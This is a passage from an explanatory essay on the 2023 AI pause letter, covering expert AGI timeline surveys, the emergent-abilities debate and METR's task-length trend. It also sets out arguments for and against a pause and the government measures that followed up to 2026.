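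|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 | Every task | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Every occupation | 2164 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
| Samotsvety forecasters, January 2023 | AGI | 2041 |

The date by which experts expected machines to be able to do every task moved 13 years closer in little more than a year. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several rival models all came out between the two surveys, so the change can't be attributed to GPT-4 alone, and the second survey also drew on a wider group. But the wording of the question made a much bigger difference than the year. In 2023, the dates for every task and every occupation were 69 years apart. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. People could therefore cite the same survey as evidence that experts thought AGI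 was near or that they thought it was far off.

*When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* gives an estimate from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records in prediction contests. The estimate predates GPT-4's release and has a standard deviation of nine years. The page also lists the timelines of three people who discussed "transformative" AI in 2023 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did). Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2027, Ajeya Cotra's was 2036 and Ege Erdil's was 2073. All three could see what GPT-4 did, so the 46-year gap between the earliest and latest medians must come mostly from their other assumptions.

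Even grading old forecasts takes judgement. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which reviews 32 milestones from an expert survey, says it is "hard and subjective" to decide exactly when AI first reached a milestone.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Extrapolating from GPT-4 makes sense only if progress is fairly smooth. The pause letter suggested otherwise when it warned of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". An emergent ability is one that seems absent in smaller models and appears suddenly in larger ones. Jason Wei and colleagues had collected many examples, including arithmetic, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). If abilities do appear suddenly, GPT-4's failures were not very reassuring, since the next model might gain several of the missing abilities at once.

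Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the answer earns a mark only if every step is right. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of a correct answer is *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right | Longest chain with at least an even chance |
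|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 35% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 68 steps |

If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 80 to 95 percent, its score on ten-step problems that require every step to be right rises from 11 to 60 percent. On a graph, the ability seems to appear suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. They also found that more than 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities on BIG-bench, the collection of tests that had leaked into GPT-4's training data, occurred under just two scoring methods.

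Wei answered in a blog post that the strict score is often the one people care about. People want sums to be exactly right, and a program with one wrong line may not run. The two points are compatible. If models improve gradually at each step of a task, researchers who measure the steps can see a new ability coming, while someone who looks only at finished work will see a system go from useless to useful in a year.

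### After GPT-4

The same arithmetic helps to explain the progress after GPT-4, because small gains in reliability let a model complete much longer tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. They then estimated the length of task that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. This was about five minutes for GPT-4 and about 50 minutes for the best model of early 2025. The length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

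GPT-4 was therefore one point on a fast trend that had started years earlier. Two years of doubling every seven months turns five minutes into 54, so anyone who had known the trend in March 2023 could have predicted the 2025 result almost exactly. But Kwa and colleagues published their measurements two years after the pause letter, so in 2023 people had to judge the rate from their impressions.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested something closer to what most people mean by doing a job. It gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at that time met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects. This is another all-or-nothing score, so it probably left out a lot of partly successful work, and a modest gain in reliability could raise it quickly.

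Progress since GPT-4 is clearer in mathematics. In March 2023 Bubeck said that GPT-4 could not prove new theorems, but he thought it "plausible" that a later model would, and later models have. On the Microsoft Research podcast he imagined GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He wondered what it would mean if no human could understand the proof. He guessed that the hypothesis would count as proved, but asked whether that was really what people had wanted, since mathematics is also a language between humans.

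Some of this progress came from later training and tools rather than from abilities that GPT-4 already had. GPT-4 showed that a single network could acquire broad knowledge and some reasoning, mostly by predicting text, but not that it could work reliably for hours. Developers later used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models to reason at length. They also gave the models tools and ways to check their own work. The proof assistant Lean is especially useful for checking because it can reject a faulty step at once.

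Some people expected these additions. Amodei said in August 2023 that longer tasks would depend on reinforcement learning, and that he didn't expect the reinforcement learning to need much extra computation. About three years later, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that progress had gone roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". His case for short timelines relied on a view about which methods would work next, which he could not have got from GPT-4's exam results.

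Most of the 2023 forecasts cover periods that have not yet ended. Hinton's "maybe only five" years end in 2028, and Bengio's range runs from 2028 to 2043. Hinton, now 78, expects AI to surpass human intelligence within his lifetime, according to Fortune (2026). Bengio was less definite in Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026). He said AI might perform most human tasks within five years, or progress might slow if the technology hit limits nobody had yet seen.

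## Was a pause justified?

The value of a pause depended on how much harm the next models might do, how much of that harm a pause would prevent, and what drawbacks the pause would have. A pause could therefore have been worthwhile even if AGI was decades away, or useless even if it was close. The letter's supporters had good reasons to worry about harm, but few explained how a six-month pause would prevent much of it. The laboratories never agreed on a pause, and governments chose milder measures.

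### The precautionary argument

A pause is worth its cost *C* if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the next models cause a catastrophe, *r* is the share of that risk a pause would remove, and *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens. Suppose the loss is 1,000 times the cost of the pause, the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, and a pause removes a tenth of the risk. Then the left side is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000*C*, which equals *C*, and the pause breaks even. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knew the real ones.

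| Case | *p* | *r* | *L* | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely catastrophe | 1% | 10% | 1,000*C* | *C* |
| Same catastrophe, less effective pause | 1% | 1% | 1,000*C* | 0.1*C* |
| Likelier but smaller harm | 50% | 10% | 20*C* | *C* |

The last row shows how someone could support a pause without thinking AGI was near. A harm that is fifty times as likely as another but a fiftieth as large does the same expected damage. A pause could make *r* negative if careful developers stopped and careless ones carried on.

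### Why people signed

Marcus signed the pause letter although he still agreed with LeCun that LLMs were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. He explained in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that he was worried about "Mediocre AI", unreliable software that companies deploy widely and connect to the outside world. He thought access mattered more than intelligence, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. One company had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool. Marcus expected criminals to use such models for fraud and propaganda, and thought that in the worst case propaganda might help start a nuclear war. But he told the Taipei Times in June that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk", and he did not sign the extinction statement.

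The pause, however, would have left GPT-4 on the market, so *r* was close to zero for harms from models already in use. Marcus's argument is therefore a better case for limiting what companies may connect a model to than for halting training. He knew the letter was imperfect, and VentureBeat quotes him as saying that he "didn't let perfect be the enemy of the good".

*Why They're Worried*, by two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), reports that many other early signatories felt the same way. The students sent 143 emails, mostly to the first signatories whose addresses they could find, and heard from 37 people, 21 of whom they interviewed. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Respondents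 signed to give companies an excuse for caution, push regulators to act or get the public's attention, and their worries ranged from fraud and lost jobs to the power of a few large firms.

The sample is small, tilted towards MIT and limited to people who chose to reply, so we can't infer from it what the tens of thousands of signatories thought. But some experts in it signed without believing that catastrophe was near or that a pause would happen. Signing had very little downside for them and brought publicity, so it could make sense even if they thought a real pause would fail the inequality. The list of names is therefore poor evidence that a pause was good policy.

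One of the interviewees, the software researcher James Koppel, wanted a halt, arguing that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity. This is a serious argument for a permanent ban, which would remove most of the risk if governments could enforce it, but a much weaker one for waiting six months and then building the same thing.

### Attention to present harms

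The letter's footnotes included "Stochastic Parrots", a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (a different researcher from Melanie Mitchell). The four objected within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's institute, DAIR, attributes AI's harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The four researchers wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

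Narayanan and Kapoor made the same objection in more detail in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. For each future danger in the letter, they described a problem that already existed or might soon, and that a pause on training larger models would not fix. They doubted that LLMs would cause a flood of propaganda, because spreading disinformation is harder than writing it. They worried more about people trusting wrong answers, as the news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. They also noted that companies had trained image generators on artists' work without paying for it, and that hackers might soon be able to get personal data out of AI assistants.

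Marcus replied that it was "not an either/or situation". Sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, he wrote, but doctors should still work on sepsis. A working group at the Institute for Advanced Study also thought that both present harms and uncertain future ones deserved urgent attention, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore future risks altogether, but it doesn't show that a pause would help with present harms. A government could pay artists or make AI assistants more secure without a pause.

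### Lost benefits and enforcement

LeCun and Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, discussed the letter online in April 2023. In the conversation, published as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng said that a better model than GPT-4 would help a lot of people, for example in education and health care, so delaying it would do harm. He also thought AGI might be 30 to 50 years away, and couldn't see what a six-month delay would achieve so early.

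Timelines do matter here, because six months is 1 percent of 50 years but 10 percent of five years, the shortest estimate Hinton was giving that spring. If AGI was close, a pause would have added proportionally more time to prepare, so *r* might have been higher as well as *p*.

LeCun thought it was too early to work out how to make human-level AI safe, since nobody can design seat belts for a car that doesn't exist. He wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone. Governments could stop a product if a small trial revealed real harm. This is how cars and aircraft became safe, but it works only if early failures are small enough to learn from. Benjamin Rosman, one of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, feared that with AI there might be "only one shot at getting something right".

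Ng did approve of the precautions biologists took in 1975, when they agreed at the Asilomar conference on containment rules for some experiments with recombinant DNA. He approved because an engineered disease could plausibly escape and infect people, whereas he saw no realistic way for AI to escape. He therefore disagreed with the letter about the size of *p*, not about whether researchers should ever hold back before a disaster happens.

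Ng also objected that a pause was unworkable. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng (2023) wrote that he expected companies to keep competing unless governments stepped in, and that government intervention would be even worse for competition and innovation. One investor quoted in Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) saw no chance that China or Russia would stop. AI Snake Oil argued that LLMs were far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons and that the know-how was already widespread. A small version of Meta's LLaMA model, roughly as capable as GPT-3, could run on a 2020 MacBook.

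The pause proposed in the letter would not have applied to LLaMA, because it covered only training models more powerful than GPT-4. That training needed thousands of specialised chips, which few companies had, and governments can track large computing centres much more easily than copies of a small model. A short pause among the leading American companies was probably enforceable in 2023. A long one would have been harder to enforce, because more developers would have reached the limit each year as chips and methods improved.

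A pause might also have left much of the progress unaffected. AI Snake Oil said that the main gains were now coming from connecting models to other software instead of making them larger. By mid-April, Altman was also predicting the end of giant models, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023). They were partly right. Developers went on to spend heavily on computing power, but reasoning and tools also made models much more capable.

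### Who would gain from restrictions

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, thought AI restrictions would mainly benefit the companies already in the lead. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he compared the campaign for restrictions to Prohibition, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers exploited for profit. He cast AI executives as the bootleggers, since new rules could protect them from start-ups and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. He wanted no regulatory barriers to open source and considered Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk.

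A week after the letter, open-source developers at LAION, a nonprofit that publishes AI training data, started a counter-petition. In *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (2023), Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues called slowing down "untenable". They expected companies and states to keep developing AI "in the dark" while public researchers lost the chance to check that work. They proposed a publicly funded computing centre with at least 100,000 advanced chips, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

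The worry about bootleggers applies more to OpenAI's proposal for licences than to the pause. Licences can keep out new competitors, whereas a limit just above GPT-4 would have let OpenAI's competitors catch up. The petition's point about secrecy is stronger, because a pause that public laboratories obeyed and secret ones ignored would make *r* negative. Still, Schuhmann and colleagues wanted safety laboratories with security levels like those in biology, so they did not think every experiment should be open to everyone.

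Andreessen also complained that nobody had offered a testable hypothesis about AI killing people. He was right that *p* was a guess, but that is no reason to set it to zero. The writer Alan Jacobs points out in notes on the essay that Andreessen promises AI tutors with infinite compassion, then dismisses the danger because AI is only code and wants nothing. Jacobs also notes that Andreessen questions other people's financial motives without mentioning that he stands to get richer if AI succeeds.

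### Why six months?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending the year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, put several hard questions to the letter's supporters in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. He asked whether the same reasoning would have stopped the printing press, why the pause should last six months and not six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to start again. He also asked how people who had ridiculed GPT-4 as stupid could now call it dangerous. If stupidity was the problem, he argued, a smarter GPT-5 should be safer.

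Marcus's point about access suggests an answer to the last question. People will trust a smarter model with more important work, so it could make fewer mistakes and still do more damage. Aaronson thought Yudkowsky's supporters had consistent answers to the other questions. In their view, AI differed from the printing press because it might become to people what people are to orangutans. They thought a six-month pause was far too short but better than nothing, and that development could resume once researchers understood the systems well enough to explain mathematically why they were safe. Aaronson couldn't see how training GPT-5 would lead to everyone's death, though he said one major tragedy caused by a generative model might make him support a pause.

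People with milder fears had no obvious point at which to end a pause. One of Aaronson's colleagues had signed the letter because researchers who studied ChatGPT's safety found their work obsolete when GPT-4 came out. Aaronson joked that six months was just long enough to get papers into academic conferences.

One of his readers, Alexis Hunt, proposed 18 months, which would give governments time to write rules for known problems while forcing them to act quickly. The letter would have been easier to defend if it had asked for the pause to last until the safety protocols it called for were finished, since those protocols were the main way a pause could have reduced the risk. As it stood, the laboratories could have resumed work after six months without agreeing on anything.

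### What the laboratories did

A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the Future of Life Institute in *The Pause Letter* that the AI companies "have not paused" and had if anything sped up. For a while, though, OpenAI's plans were close to what the letter asked. At an MIT event on 13 April 2023, Altman said the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", Gizmodo reported. According to Business Insider, he agreed with parts of the letter and pointed out that OpenAI had waited more than six months after finishing GPT-4's training before releasing it. But he thought the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The Decoder (2023) quotes him as saying that it had left out the safety problems of what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4.

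OpenAI set this schedule itself and could have changed it, and no outsider audited it. If the company was not going to train a larger model in those six months, a pause would have had little downside for the company and would also have prevented little.

Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the letter's date, so he was already setting up a competitor to OpenAI when he signed. He announced the company in July, and critics often mistakenly describe him as founding a rival after calling for a pause. A limit at GPT-4's level would have helped any company starting from behind. That doesn't prove he signed for this reason, but his case is the best example of the conflict of interest Andreessen had in mind.

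### What governments did

American polls that spring found considerably more support for a pause than opposition. This means that a pause might have been popular, though not that it would have worked. No government imposed one. They took these steps instead:

| Measure | What it involved | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce, 2023 | A government team to study and test advanced models | Now the AI Security Institute, which still tests them |
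| US voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies promised safety tests before release and work on watermarks | Never legally binding |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Developers of the largest models had to give the government their safety test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 28 countries signed a declaration on cooperating over AI safety | Not binding, but led to further summits |
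| EU AI Act, 2024 | Makers of general-purpose models must document them, and makers of the most powerful must also assess and reduce serious risks | These duties have applied to new models since August 2025 |

The executive order and the EU law both used the amount of computation in a training run to identify the most powerful models, as the Future of Life Institute had suggested for the pause. Developers who crossed the threshold had to do more reporting and testing, but they could continue training.

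All these measures came after the letter, but it may not have caused them. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. VentureBeat reported that when the letter appeared, Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher in Berlin, complained on Twitter that it ignored a European process that was already "well-advanced". ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also given politicians plenty of reason to act even without the letter. Aguirre lists the order, the summit and the EU law as progress without crediting the letter for them.

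The letter started a public argument, as many of its signatories wanted. Its effect on AI companies is less clear. One signatory, Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia, thought the companies had slowed down but admitted it was impossible to know. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

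### The 2025 call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a new statement, this time calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed it, along with Prince Harry and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice. The Decoder quotes Russell as saying that it was a proposal to require adequate safety measures, rather than a ban "in the usual sense".

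The new statement at least answers Aaronson's question about when development could resume, because it sets conditions instead of a time limit. It would also be less disruptive than a general pause, since companies could keep improving ordinary AI. But somebody would have to decide when scientists had reached a consensus, and regulators would have to recognise that a project was heading for superintelligence before it got there. A limit on computation is much easier to check, though a developer with a more efficient method could reach superintelligence without exceeding it.
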